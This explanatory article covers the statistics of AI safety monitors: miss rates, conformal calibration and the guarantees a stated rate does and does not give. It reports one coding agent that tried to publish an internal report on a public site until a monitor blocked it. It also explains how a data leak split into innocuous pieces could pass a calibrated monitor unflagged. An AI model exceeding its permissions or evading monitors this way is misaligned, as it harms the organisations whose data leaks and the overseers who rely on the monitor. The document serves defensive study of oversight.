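# What a stated miss rate for an AI safety monitor promises a single deployment

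## Safety monitors, miss rates and three kinds of guarantee

A safety monitor is a classifier that runs alongside an AI system and flags outputs or actions that look dangerous. Developers use monitors because training does not prevent every harmful reply and people cannot read all the traffic of a widely used system. A flag may block a reply, send the case to a slower, more careful check, or bring in a human reviewer.

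Safety monitors miss some dangerous cases, and developers sometimes publish how many. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* reported in 2025 that one monitor caught 98.7% of unsafe conversations, a miss rate of 1.3%. The guarantee that such a figure gives someone relying on a single deployed monitor depends on how the developer obtained it and what it averages over.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

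Some monitors check what a model writes. OpenAI describes one that looks for biological and chemical risks and can block a reply, such as one with instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen. Other monitors check the actions of AI agents, which are language models that can run commands, edit files and send data. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes a case from inside the company. Its coding agent, Claude Code, failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The monitor blocked the action and prompted the user to choose what to do next.

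A monitor typically gives each case a suspicion score and flags the case when the score reaches a threshold. Some researchers apply the same logic to a safety score, flagging low values instead of high ones. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) update an estimate of how safe a text is while a language model is still writing it, and raise the alarm at the first step where the estimate drops below the threshold.

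The miss rate is the share of dangerous cases that the monitor does not flag, and recall is one minus the miss rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor does flag. The two rates have different denominators, which matters because dangerous cases are rare. If one case in a thousand is dangerous, a monitor that never flags anything misclassifies only 0.1% of cases, but its miss rate is 100%.

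Lowering the threshold reduces the miss rate but increases the false-alarm rate, and raising it does the reverse. A developer can bring the miss rate to zero by flagging everything, so a low miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar trade-off between two stages of checking. A quick first check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second check clears most of the false alarms but increases misses.

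A developer needs a better score to improve both rates at once. Schirmer and colleagues compared two scores for spotting wrong solutions to mathematics problems. With a false-alarm target of about 30%, the monitors caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions when they used a score from a dedicated checking model, and around half when they used a score based on the confidence of the model that wrote the solutions.

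A stated rate should also specify whether a case is one reply, one action or a whole transcript, because the same monitor has a different rate for each. Gao (2026) gives an example for false alarms in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. If each step of a harmless task has an independent 5% chance of setting off an alarm, a ten-step task has about a 40% chance of setting off at least one.

### Setting a threshold and testing one

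Suppose a developer wants a monitor to miss no more than 5% of dangerous transcripts. The developer gathers a calibration set of 99 transcripts that experts have labelled dangerous, runs the monitor on them and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The developer then sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest score. If no two scores are equal, four transcripts score below the threshold, and the monitor would miss those four.

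This rule comes from conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods for turning a model's scores into decisions with a bounded error rate. Angelopoulos and Bates (2023) explain in *Conformal Prediction* that the bound holds for any score, however poor, but the quality of the score determines whether the result is useful. Under this rule, a monitor whose scores are pure noise would still have a miss rate of around 5%, but its threshold would be so low that it flagged about 95% of all transcripts, including harmless ones.

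Four misses out of 99 is about 4%, but this figure doesn't measure the monitor's miss rate. The developer chose the number of misses to allow during calibration, and the rule leaves four transcripts below the threshold whatever the monitor and transcripts are. To measure the miss rate, the developer needs a test set of other labelled dangerous transcripts that played no part in choosing the threshold. The developer then keeps the threshold fixed and counts how many of these transcripts the monitor misses.

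Test results can differ greatly from calibration results, as *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) shows for false alarms. For two language models, the researchers chose thresholds that flagged none of 192 harmless calibration replies. On a separate test set, the monitor flagged 15 of 192 harmless replies from one model (7.8%) and 69 of 192 from the other (35.9%). For the first model, the stricter threshold also reduced catches from 11 of 19 to one of 19. The test set used both new request templates and new source formats, so the experiment cannot show which change caused the extra false alarms. In one of Gao's experiments with agents, thresholds meant to hold false alarms to 10% produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on test data.

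A test result applies only to the kind of case in the test set. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's monitor missed 7% of synthetic attacks built to find its weak points, and warns against treating this as the miss rate on real traffic.

### Three guarantees

The claim "this monitor misses at most 5% of dangerous cases" can mean three different things. Statisticians worked out the differences for prediction in general, using the term "coverage". A prediction covers a case when it includes the true answer. A monitor covers a dangerous case by flagging it, so 95% coverage means a miss rate of 5%.

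The weakest meaning is a marginal guarantee. If the developer repeated the whole exercise many times, each time with 99 fresh transcripts, a newly computed threshold and one new dangerous transcript, the monitor would miss the new transcript in at most 5% of the repetitions. This limit applies to the average over calibration sets and new cases, with only the scoring method and the source of the transcripts held fixed. Some thresholds may miss 3% of dangerous cases and others 8%, and the developer does not learn which kind the one actual calibration produced. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, point out that a marginal guarantee does not even rule out an unusual batch of data that leads to errors on nearly all future cases.

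A calibration-conditional guarantee treats the 99 transcripts the developer collected, and the threshold set from them, as fixed, and averages only over new dangerous cases. That threshold has a true miss rate, which the developer cannot observe directly. The guarantee is that this rate is 5% or less, with a stated confidence of, say, 95%. The confidence applies to the procedure, meaning that at least 95% of the sets of 99 transcripts the developer might have drawn would lead to a threshold with a true miss rate of 5% or less.

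Schirmer and colleagues call this control "with high probability", as opposed to "in expectation". It requires a more cautious threshold and usually more calibration data, and they suggest it where a single safety violation would have serious consequences and there is enough data. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, calls the same guarantee training-conditional validity. Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, prefers the term "tolerance region" and lists "probably approximately correct" (PAC) among the equivalents.

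An input-conditional guarantee requires the chance of a miss to be at most 5% for every dangerous transcript, so easy cases can no longer make up for hard ones. For each transcript, that chance is averaged over the draw of the calibration set and any randomness in the scoring, since a monitor that is itself a language model may score the same text differently on two runs. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who predicts how patients will respond to a drug. The predictions could be right for 95% of all patients and for none of those under 25, as long as they were right for more than 95% of the older ones, but an input-conditional guarantee rules this out.

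Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the dangerous calibration cases, with n = 99, and let X be a new dangerous case. Let s be the score, and let T be the threshold that the developer computes from the calibration cases. The monitor misses X when s(X) < T. The target α is 0.05. For any fixed threshold t, let m(t) be its true miss rate, the probability that s(X) < t.

The marginal guarantee is

P( s(X) < T ) ≤ α,

where the probability covers both X₁, …, Xₙ and X. When the cases are independent draws, this is the same as requiring that m(T) be at most α on average over calibration sets.

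The calibration-conditional guarantee is

P( m(T) ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability covers only X₁, …, Xₙ, because m has already averaged over the new case. A confidence of 95% corresponds to δ = 0.05.

The input-conditional guarantee is

P( s(x) < T ) ≤ α for every dangerous input x,

where the probability covers X₁, …, Xₙ and any randomness in the score. On paper it differs from the marginal guarantee by one small letter: x is a particular transcript and X a random one. (The formal definitions say "almost every" x, to leave out inputs that together have probability zero.)

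These formulas cover only dangerous cases, so harmless traffic cannot lower the miss rate. Vovk calls a guarantee that holds within one class label-conditional, and notes that it separately controls the counterparts of misses and false alarms. Researchers usually also want the guarantees to be distribution-free, meaning they hold whatever the probability distribution of the data.

Even a distribution-free guarantee assumes something about how the calibration cases relate to the new one. The marginal guarantee needs them to be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. If 99 calibration transcripts and a new one are exchangeable, the new transcript's score is equally likely to hold any rank from lowest to highest. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, but so are some cases that are not independent. For example, if a developer picks one tester at random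 and shuffles a hundred of that person's transcripts, the transcripts are exchangeable even though they all share the tester's habits.

A calibration-conditional guarantee requires more than exchangeability. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the threshold is a quantile of the sample, and without independence, the sample's quantiles may not be close to the true ones.

### Two meanings of "my deployment"

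A company that asks for a guarantee about "my deployment" may be asking about the threshold. The developer calibrated once and installed the resulting threshold. The company wants to know how well that threshold works, and an average over calibrations that never took place is little help. It needs a calibration-conditional guarantee.

But the company may also mean its own traffic, with its users' languages, tasks and tricks. More confidence about the threshold does not help here, because a calibration-conditional guarantee still averages over all the dangerous cases in the population from which the calibration set came. The company needs claims about particular inputs, about groups of cases named in advance (a group-conditional guarantee), or about distribution shift, the difference between the calibration cases and those seen in use. Statisticians use the word "conditional" for both concerns.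 Barber and colleagues warn in a footnote that conditioning on the calibration data, as Vovk does, is very different from conditioning on the new case.

To see how much room this leaves, suppose that 5% of dangerous transcripts belong to one type, say those in which an agent leaks data in many small pieces that each look innocent. The monitor scores all of these below the threshold and every other dangerous transcript above it. The overall miss rate is then

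0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 0% = 5%.

The monitor meets its target exactly but never catches a leak of this type. It would still miss every one even if we were certain that the threshold's true miss rate was 5%.

The calibration would probably not reveal the problem either. A set of 99 dangerous transcripts contains about five such leaks on average, but the rule leaves four transcripts below the threshold in any case, so the count alone cannot reveal the problem. Somebody who read those four might notice that they resembled each other.

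This matters more at some companies than at others. If leaks in small pieces make up 40% of a company's dangerous transcripts, the monitor's miss rate there is 40%, even though the threshold is the same and the rate in the developer's documentation is still 5%.

Barber and colleagues give the general rule that a type's share of the dangerous cases, multiplied by its miss rate, cannot exceed the overall miss rate. An overall rate of 5% therefore allows a miss rate of up to 50% for a type with a 10% share, and up to 100% for a type with a 5% share. A developer could limit the miss rate for every sizeable type by lowering the overall rate. Guaranteeing at most 5% for each type with a share of 5% or more would require an overall rate of 0.25%, and the low threshold needed to achieve this would cause more false alarms.

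## Guarantees that hold on average over calibrations

A marginal guarantee takes less data than a calibration-conditional or input-conditional one. A developer can get one for any monitor through split conformal prediction, which involves sorting a list of scores and counting up from the bottom. It is called "split" because the developer keeps the calibration cases apart from the data used to train the monitor. In their textbook, Angelopoulos and colleagues credit the method to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and others, and relate it to work on tolerance regions that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in the 1940s.

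### The procedure and its proof

For a target miss rate α, the developer takes four steps:

1. Collect n dangerous cases that played no part in training the monitor, and score each one.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Compute k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋, which is α(n + 1) rounded down.
4. Set the threshold T at the k-th lowest score, so that the monitor flags every case scoring T or more. If k is 0, flag everything.

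*Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) applies exactly this rule to a camera-based fire alarm, where the dangerous cases are images that contain fire or smoke.

The proof needs only ranks. Put the new dangerous case together with the n calibration cases, which makes n + 1 scores, and suppose for now that no two are equal. If the cases are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to hold any of the n + 1 ranks. The monitor misses the new case when its score is below the k-th lowest calibration score. That happens exactly when the new score is among the k lowest of all n + 1, and the chance of this is k/(n + 1). So

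P( s(X) < T ) = k/(n + 1) ≤ α.

In the earlier example of 99 dangerous transcripts and a 5% target, k = ⌊0.05 × 100⌋ = 5, so the threshold was the fifth-lowest score. The chance of missing a new transcript is 5/100, exactly the target.

If some scores are equal, the chance of a miss is at most k/(n + 1) and may be much smaller. This matters when the monitor is a language model that rates transcripts from 1 to 10. If five or more of the 99 dangerous transcripts get a rating of 1, the threshold is 1 and the monitor flags every transcript, so the guarantee holds but the monitor is useless.

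The "+ 1" in the formula is easy to leave out, and with few cases the omission can raise the chance of a miss well above the target. Suppose a developer has 20 dangerous transcripts and reasons that a 5% target allows one miss. The threshold would then be the second-lowest score, and the chance of missing a new dangerous transcript would be 2/21, or 9.5%. The correct rule gives k = ⌊0.05 × 21⌋ = 1, which allows no misses among the 20 and has a 4.8% chance of missing the next one. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which presents a failure detector for robots, uses the uncorrected version and therefore treats its error level as approximate.

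### How few dangerous cases it takes

The rule gives a usable threshold once k reaches 1, which happens when n is at least 1/α − 1. So 19 dangerous cases are enough for a 5% target, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. At these minimum sizes, the threshold is the lowest calibration score.

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) shows that 30 dangerous cases are enough to tune a warning system to a "provable" 5% miss rate. Yet if a monitor with a fixed threshold catches all of 30 dangerous test cases, that can't establish with much confidence that its miss rate is below 5%, because a monitor with a true miss rate of 5% would do the same about 21% of the time. The paper raises this difficulty itself.

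Both statements are correct. The test concerns one threshold, while the rank argument is about how often a new case falls below a threshold that varies with the calibration cases. Calibration sets that put the threshold too high are offset by others that put it too low, so the argument doesn't show that any particular threshold is good.

For the same reason, more calibration data does not improve the guarantee. The chance of a miss is 5% with either 19 or 9,999 calibration cases. The larger set keeps the true miss rate closer to its average, but a marginal guarantee does not reflect this.

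Luo and colleagues prove that no rule can make up for having fewer cases than the minimum if it uses only the ranking of the scores and must work for every distribution. With n dangerous cases, such a rule has a false-alarm rate of at least 1 − (n + 1)α. A developer with nine dangerous cases and a 5% target would therefore have to flag at least half of all harmless traffic. This lower limit reaches zero at 19 cases. In practice, they suggest using somewhat more than the minimum, about 1.5/α − 1 cases, or 29 for a 5% target.

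They also estimate how many dangerous cases a calibration-conditional guarantee would need, and conclude that the number grows with 1/α² instead of 1/α. For a 5% limit with 95% confidence, their formula gives about 600. Their estimate overstates the difference, because the general-purpose inequality they use is loose when miss rates are small.

### Why only dangerous cases count

In these formulas, n counts only dangerous cases. A 5% limit on all errors combined could not replace a limit on the miss rate, because when dangerous cases are rare, a monitor can miss all of them and still have a total error rate far below 5%.

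If one case in a thousand is dangerous, keeping the miss rate to 5% by limiting all errors requires a limit of 0.005%, or one error in 20,000 cases. By the same arithmetic as before, that takes at least 19,999 labelled cases. About 20 of them would be dangerous, roughly as many as the direct method uses, but the developer would have to label a thousand times as many cases to get them. False alarms would also count against the limit.

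Another advantage of calibrating only on dangerous cases is that their frequency doesn't matter, so a developer can collect them deliberately, for instance by paying testers to produce them. Luo and colleagues imitated this by deleting safe examples from their data until unsafe ones were over-represented, and their results did not change noticeably. The dangerous cases must still resemble those that the monitor will be used on, and transcripts written by testers may not resemble them.

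The class of cases used for calibration also determines which error the guarantee limits. Many robot monitors come with a guarantee about false alarms, because developers have many successful runs to calibrate on and few failures. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares four earlier failure detectors and shows that all four have a formal guarantee on false alarms but none on missed failures. So a reader who sees "conformal guarantee" in a monitor's documentation still has to check which kind of case the developer calibrated on.

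### From misses to degrees of harm

A miss is all or nothing, but a monitor can catch part of the harm in an agent's transcript, such as seven of ten harmful actions. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to any loss that has an upper limit B and never rises as the threshold becomes looser. For a monitor, a looser threshold is a lower one.

Let Lᵢ(t) be the loss on calibration case i at threshold t. The developer chooses the highest threshold for which

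( L₁(t) + … + Lₙ(t) + B ) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra B stands for the new case's loss, which is not yet known and so is set to the maximum possible. The expected loss on the new case is then at most α, where the expectation is taken over both the calibration cases and the new one.

To see why, imagine a developer who could see the new case in advance and use its actual loss in place of B. The actual loss is never more than B, so this developer's threshold would be at least as high as the real developer's. At that threshold, the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α. Because the cases are exchangeable, they all have the same expected loss, so the new case's expected loss is also at most α. Lowering the threshold never increases the loss, so the real developer's expected loss on the new case is at most α too.

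If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, B is 1 and the rule becomes the one for ordinary misses. With 99 transcripts and a 5% target, the calibration losses may add up to at most 4, since (4 + 1)/100 = 5%. If the loss is the share of a transcript's harmful actions that the monitor misses, a total of 4 could come from four transcripts in which it missed every harmful action, or from forty in which it missed one in ten.

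The loss can also account for severity. If an ordinary miss counts as 1 and the worst possible miss counts as 10, then B is 10, and keeping the expected loss to 0.05 requires at least 10/0.05 − 1 = 199 dangerous cases, even if the monitor catches all of them. The possibility of one very bad miss raises the data requirement whether or not such a case appears in the calibration set.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues tested the method on medical images, where the loss was the share of a polyp's pixels that a model failed to mark. They calibrated on 1,000 images with a target of 10% and checked the result on 781 others. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average loss was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

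The guarantee depends on the loss never rising as the threshold is lowered. Total error can rise, for example, because it counts false alarms as well as misses. For such losses, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues show that the rule can fail as badly as the upper limit B allows. They restore the guarantee by replacing the loss at each threshold with the largest loss at that threshold or any looser one, but this can make the monitor very cautious. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) takes another approach, splitting the proof into two steps: a loss that never rises makes the choice of threshold stable, and stability gives the guarantee. Other stable procedures can therefore have their own guarantees.

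### What warning systems promise their users

Researchers in robotics and aviation have applied these methods to warning systems, where a missed alarm can mean a collision. Their experiments support the mathematics, but their wording can mislead. A driver or pilot will often read the guarantee as a promise about the one system in front of them, when it holds on average over calibrations.

Luo and colleagues built a warning system for drivers that predicts the movements of nearby cars and scores how close they are likely to come. On driving recordings from Boston and Singapore, with 50 to 70 unsafe examples for calibration, the average miss rate over 100 random splits was within the theoretical limit, and false alarms were well below 1%. A second system predicted when a robot gripper would fail to pick up an object. At a 5% target, it missed 5% of the failures and gave false alarms on 11%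 of the good grasps. At a 10% target, it missed 10% of the failures and gave false alarms on 4% of the good grasps. When random numbers replaced the score, the miss rate still stayed within the limit, but the false-alarm rate was between 90% and 95%.

Luo and colleagues promise in their abstract that fewer than a fraction ε of unsafe situations will occur without an alert. Their proof averages over the unsafe examples used to tune the system, but a driver would take the promise as a statement about the system in the car. They call their guarantee "marginal" and discuss at length how it differs from a stronger one. But they also write that it "always holds", whereas a calibration-conditional guarantee holds only with probability 1 − δ. This comparison is misleading because a marginal guarantee includes the risk of an unlucky calibration in its average, while a calibration-conditional guarantee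 states that risk separately, as δ.

Their results show that the risk is not negligible. In one set of recordings, with a target of 6%, the measured miss rate had a variance of 0.0014 across splits, which they describe as very low. That is a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, more than half the target. Some of this variation comes from the small number of unsafe test cases and some from the threshold.

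Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, had a person watch simulated robot flights and stop any that looked unsafe. Their system raises an alert when the robot gets close to a state at which the person stopped an earlier flight. They use full conformal prediction, a variant that lets them build and calibrate the system with the same unsafe flights. With 25 unsafe flights, the lowest possible target miss rate is 1/26, or 3.8%. The standard classifiers they built for comparison needed 15 of the 25 flights for training, which left 10 for calibration and made the lowest possible target 1/11, or 9.1%.

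In one test, a quadcopter had to fly through a gate using camera images. The researchers fitted the system to 30 unsafe and 100 safe flights, and repeated this over 20 random splits. The average miss rate stayed below the target throughout. The abstract uses the phrase "guaranteed miss rate" without mentioning averaging, but the theory section explains that the guarantee holds in expectation over the training data and that the result for any one data set fluctuates. A histogram of 1,000 repetitions in that section shows how much it fluctuates.

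A related paper on test flights gives its users less information. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) simulated aircraft whose handling was partly unknown and designed a monitor to warn the pilot a quarter of a second before sideways acceleration reached a safety limit. They fitted it to 10 data sets, each with 50 unsafe flights, and tested it on 500 flights. The average miss rate stayed within the target. They state that the probability of failing to warn in time is at most ε, and describe this as "easy to interpret" for the pilot.

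The only hint that ε is an average over calibrations is in the results. One of the comparison methods slightly exceeded its limit, and according to the paper the excess would vanish "with more fits", meaning more monitors fitted to fresh data. A pilot flies with only one fitted monitor, whose true miss rate may be higher than ε.

Several sources state this kind of guarantee clearly. Directly after the proof, Sandireddy writes that the guarantee holds on average over the choice of calibration set and warns that a single split can land slightly above the target. An appendix to *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), about a robot safety filter, says that the probability covers both the calibration data and the test data, then separately describes what holds once the calibration data are fixed. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues likewise distinguish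 a guarantee "in expectation" from one "in probability". But all three are writing for readers who know some statistics. A sentence for pilots or customers would have to mention the repeated calibrations explicitly.

### When an average is enough

The marginal guarantee is better than no guarantee. Without calibration, the same threshold can give very different miss rates on different detectors. Sandireddy ran two public fire detectors with the common threshold of 0.5, and one missed 17.3% of the fire and smoke images while the other missed 8.4%. When the thresholds were calibrated to a 5% target, both detectors missed just under 5% on average over 200 random splits.

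This guarantee also avoids unnecessary caution. When no scores are equal, the chance of a miss lies between α − 1/(n + 1) and α. Extra caution can cause many more false alarms. In Sandireddy's tests, the false alarm rate was between 1.2% and 3.0% at the 5% target, but between 6.7% and 21.9% at the 1% target. Some of the hardest images showed only a tiny, distant fire or a thin plume of smoke, and the threshold had to drop almost to zero to catch them. A stronger guarantee also requires a lower threshold, so it too tends to increase false alarms.

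The guarantee suits an organisation that calibrates many monitors. Suppose a company sets up 200 monitors for different products and languages, and calibrates each on a fresh set of dangerous cases. Some will miss more than 5% and some less. If no single monitor handles most of the dangerous traffic, these differences largely cancel, and the company can expect to miss about 5% of dangerous cases overall. Similarly, a company that recalibrates one monitor every month with new cases can expect its miss rate to average about 5% over many months.

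Luo and colleagues make a similar argument for individual drivers. Most drivers face at most one collision, so they need to know only the chance that the system will miss that one. Luo and colleagues concede that the guarantee may be less comforting to a company with a large fleet, because correlations in the test data could cause failures to cluster. But failures can cluster even when the cases are independent, because the monitor uses the same threshold for all of them. With 19 calibration cases and a 5% target, the chance of missing a given new case is 1/20. After one miss, the chance of missing the next case is 2/21, nearly twice as high, because the first miss is evidence that the threshold is too high.

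The guarantee offers much less to someone who depends on a single calibration. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which describes a software package for these methods, concedes this. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) questions the guarantee's clinical relevance for the same reason.

A marginal limit of 5% by itself allows a one-in-twenty chance that calibration produces a monitor that misses everything. Split conformal calibration on independent cases does far better, but showing this takes a separate argument about the threshold actually chosen. If a developer calibrates once and gives the same threshold to 200 companies, their results still don't average over calibrations, because all 200 depend on the same draw of calibration cases.

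## Guarantees for the one calibration that was carried out

If the dangerous cases are independent draws from one source, the true miss rate varies between calibrations in a known way, whatever the monitor or source. We can therefore calculate how high the miss rate could be after an unlucky calibration, and choose a threshold that keeps it within the limit in, say, 95% of calibrations.

### How the true miss rate varies

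A dangerous case's percentile is the share of all dangerous cases that score lower. If the scores are continuous, so that ties never occur, a random dangerous case is equally likely to have any percentile between 0 and 1. The percentiles of the n calibration cases are then n random numbers between 0 and 1. The monitor misses exactly the cases that score below the threshold T, so T's percentile is the true miss rate, m(T). Since T is the k-th lowest calibration score, m(T) is the k-th smallest of those n random numbers.

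This rate exceeds a value p exactly when at most k − 1 of the numbers fall at or below p. Write B(j; n, p) for the probability of at most j successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability p. Then

P( m(T) > p ) = B(k − 1; n, p).

The distribution of m(T) is the Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, written Beta(k, n + 1 − k). Its mean is k/(n + 1), which agrees with the rank argument. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that ties can only lower the true miss rate.

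In the running example, with 99 dangerous transcripts and the threshold at the fifth-lowest score, the true miss rate follows a Beta(5, 95) distribution, with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. About 44% of calibrations produce a threshold that misses more than 5% of dangerous transcripts, and one in twenty produces a threshold that misses more than 9%. The chance of a true miss rate above 20% is less than one in 200,000.

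The table shows how this changes with the number of calibration cases, for a marginal target of 5%.

| Dangerous calibration cases | Rank of the threshold | Calibrations with a true miss rate above 5% | Miss rate that one calibration in twenty exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1st | 38% | 14.6% |
| 99 | 5th | 44% | 9.0% |
| 999 | 50th | 48% | 6.2% |
| 9,999 | 500th | 49% | 5.4% |

More calibration data reduces the chance that the miss rate ends up far above 5%, but not the chance that it ends up above 5% at all. The marginal rule is set so that the miss rate averages 5% across calibrations, so even with plenty of data, nearly half of all calibrations end up slightly above 5%.

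*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) repeats a calibration many times on synthetic data with a coverage target of 90%. When the calibration set is small, coverage varies so much that the marginal bounds, which hold on average, no longer usefully indicate what any one calibration achieves. The formula also helps explain the driving experiments of Luo and colleagues, where the measured miss rate had a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points across splits. With 50 to 70 calibration cases and a 6% target, variation in the threshold alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3 points.

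### Tolerance limits

Statisticians solved this problem in the 1940s, as Hulsman recounts. In 1941 Samuel Wilks asked how large a sample must be for limits computed from it to enclose a stated share of a population, with stated confidence. He took two values from the sorted sample as limits and showed that the distribution of the share of the population between them depends only on their ranks, not on the population. Abraham Wald extended the method to several measurements at once in 1943, and John Tukey to regions of any shape in 1947.

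A monitor's threshold is a one-sided tolerance limit, meaning that, with the stated confidence, at least 95% of dangerous cases score at or above it. Vovk showed in 2012 that split conformal prediction amounts to applying Wilks's limits to scores. The formula above shows that his binomial condition and the classical Beta condition are the same calculation. Conformal prediction adds the score, which turns something as complicated as an agent's transcript into a single number that Wilks's method can handle.

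The older literature also distinguished averages from confidence statements. In an early report for the US National Bureau of Standards, Proschan compared intervals that contain a given share of a population "on the average" with intervals that contain at least that share in a given percentage of samples.

### Choosing the threshold for a stated confidence

For a limit α and confidence 1 − δ, the developer picks the largest k for which

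B(k − 1; n, α) ≤ δ,

and sets the threshold at the k-th lowest score. With 99 dangerous transcripts and a 5% limit, the chance of exceeding the limit is 44% for the fifth-lowest score, 12% for the third-lowest and 3.9% for the second-lowest. A developer who wants 95% confidence must therefore move the threshold from the fifth-lowest score to the second-lowest, which allows one calibration miss instead of four. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) turns this calculation into an automatic rule for what it calls the "single deployed predictor", and adds a version for the misses in a future batch of fixed size.

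If even the lowest score doesn't meet the condition, the developer has too few cases and has to flag everything. The lowest score works when (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, which gives these minimum numbers of dangerous cases:

| Limit on the miss rate | Marginal guarantee | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Keeping the miss rate under a limit with 95% confidence requires about three times as many dangerous cases as the marginal guarantee. For a 5% limit, that is about 60 cases, a tenth of the roughly 600 that Luo and colleagues estimated.

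The stricter threshold also causes more false alarms, and how many depends on how well the score separates harmless cases from dangerous ones. For example, if the scores for both follow bell curves with the same spread and centres three standard deviations apart, a threshold that misses 5% of dangerous cases flags 8.8% of harmless ones. The next table shows the results when a developer demands 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 5%. The last column gives the false-alarm rate of a threshold whose miss rate equals the average in the column before it.

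| Dangerous calibration cases | Calibration misses allowed | Average true miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 1.7% | 19.2% |
| 99 | 1 | 2.0% | 17.2% |
| 999 | 38 | 3.9% | 10.8% |
| 9,999 | 463 | 4.6% | 9.4% |

With the minimum of 59 dangerous cases, the developer must accept more than twice as many false alarms to get the added confidence. With 9,999 cases the increase is small, which is the practical reason to collect more than the minimum.

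Some organisations have too few dangerous cases and can't share them, for example because the transcripts contain customers' data or instructions for making weapons. Humbert, Le Bars and colleagues (2024), in *Marginal and training-conditional guarantees in one-shot federated conformal prediction*, study a method in which each participant sends a central server one value from its own sorted list of scores. The server sorts these values and picks one. In the simplest case, three developers with 20 dangerous cases each send only their lowest score. The lowest of the three is the lowest of all 60, so it gives a 5% limit on the miss rate with 95% confidence, which no developer could have reached alone. The calculation is harder for other ranks, but Humbert and colleagues find little loss compared with pooling the data. All participants must use the same monitor, and their cases must come from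 the same distribution.

A calibration-conditional guarantee of 5% doesn't imply a marginal guarantee of 5%. The 5% of calibrations that fall outside the guarantee could have a miss rate of 100% while the rest have a miss rate of exactly 5%, for an average of 9.75%. Hulsman proves that no method with this guarantee can have a higher average. Choosing the threshold by rank gives a much lower one. For example, the second-lowest of 99 scores has an average miss rate of 2%.

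### Shortcuts and their cost

Researchers often replace the exact binomial calculation with a simpler bound. Vovk gives one that follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average can stray from its expected value. With confidence 1 − δ, a threshold calibrated to an average of α has a true miss rate of at most

α + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The added term is the same for a target of 50% as for a target of 0.1%, although small rates vary much less. Duchi (2025), in *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, proves a bound that takes this into account. The added term is

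a + √( a² + 2α(1 − α) ln(1/δ) / n ), where a = 4 ln(1/δ) / (3n).

With 999 dangerous cases, a 1% target and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality limits the true miss rate to 4.9%, Duchi's bound limits it to 2.3%, and the exact calculation limits it to 1.6%. A developer who sets one threshold for one monitor therefore has no reason to use either bound instead of the exact calculation. Duchi aims to prove guarantees for thresholds that vary with the features of a case, which have no such exact formula. The main term of his bound also shrinks as fast as anyone could hope for, at the same rate as the uncertainty in measuring a miss rate from n cases.

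### Testing a threshold that is already fixed

Instead of building the confidence into the threshold, a developer can fix a threshold by any method and then test it on fresh dangerous cases. If the monitor misses y of N test cases, the standard upper limit on its true miss rate is the value p that solves

B(y; N, p) = δ.

Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published this method in 1934. The reasoning is that if the true miss rate were higher than p, the probability of y or fewer misses would have been below δ. Their full interval also has a lower limit, but a safety claim needs only the upper one.

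Suppose the monitor misses four of 99 test transcripts. The observed miss rate is 4.0%, and the 95% upper limit is 9.0%. In the running example, where four of the 99 calibration transcripts scored below the threshold, one calibration in twenty had a miss rate above the same 9.0%. The two calculations use the same formula, although the number of misses varies in a test and the threshold varies in a calibration. Vovk notes the similarity and says that several researchers have found the test-set bound surprisingly hard to improve on.

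Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, warn that calibration-conditional conformal prediction and Clopper and Pearson's method are not interchangeable. They criticise three papers that used calibration-conditional conformal prediction to estimate how often a control system becomes unsafe. One of these papers claimed that it reduces to Clopper and Pearson's method for yes-or-no outcomes.

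Their counterexample has two calibration cases, but the problem is easier to see with 59. Suppose a monitor gives only two scores, 1 for suspicious and 0 for not suspicious. To limit the miss rate to 5% with 95% confidence, the developer sets the threshold at the lowest of the 59 scores. If the monitor gave every calibration case a 1, the threshold is 1 and the monitor flags only the cases it scores 1. If it gave any of them a 0, the threshold is 0 and the monitor flags everything.

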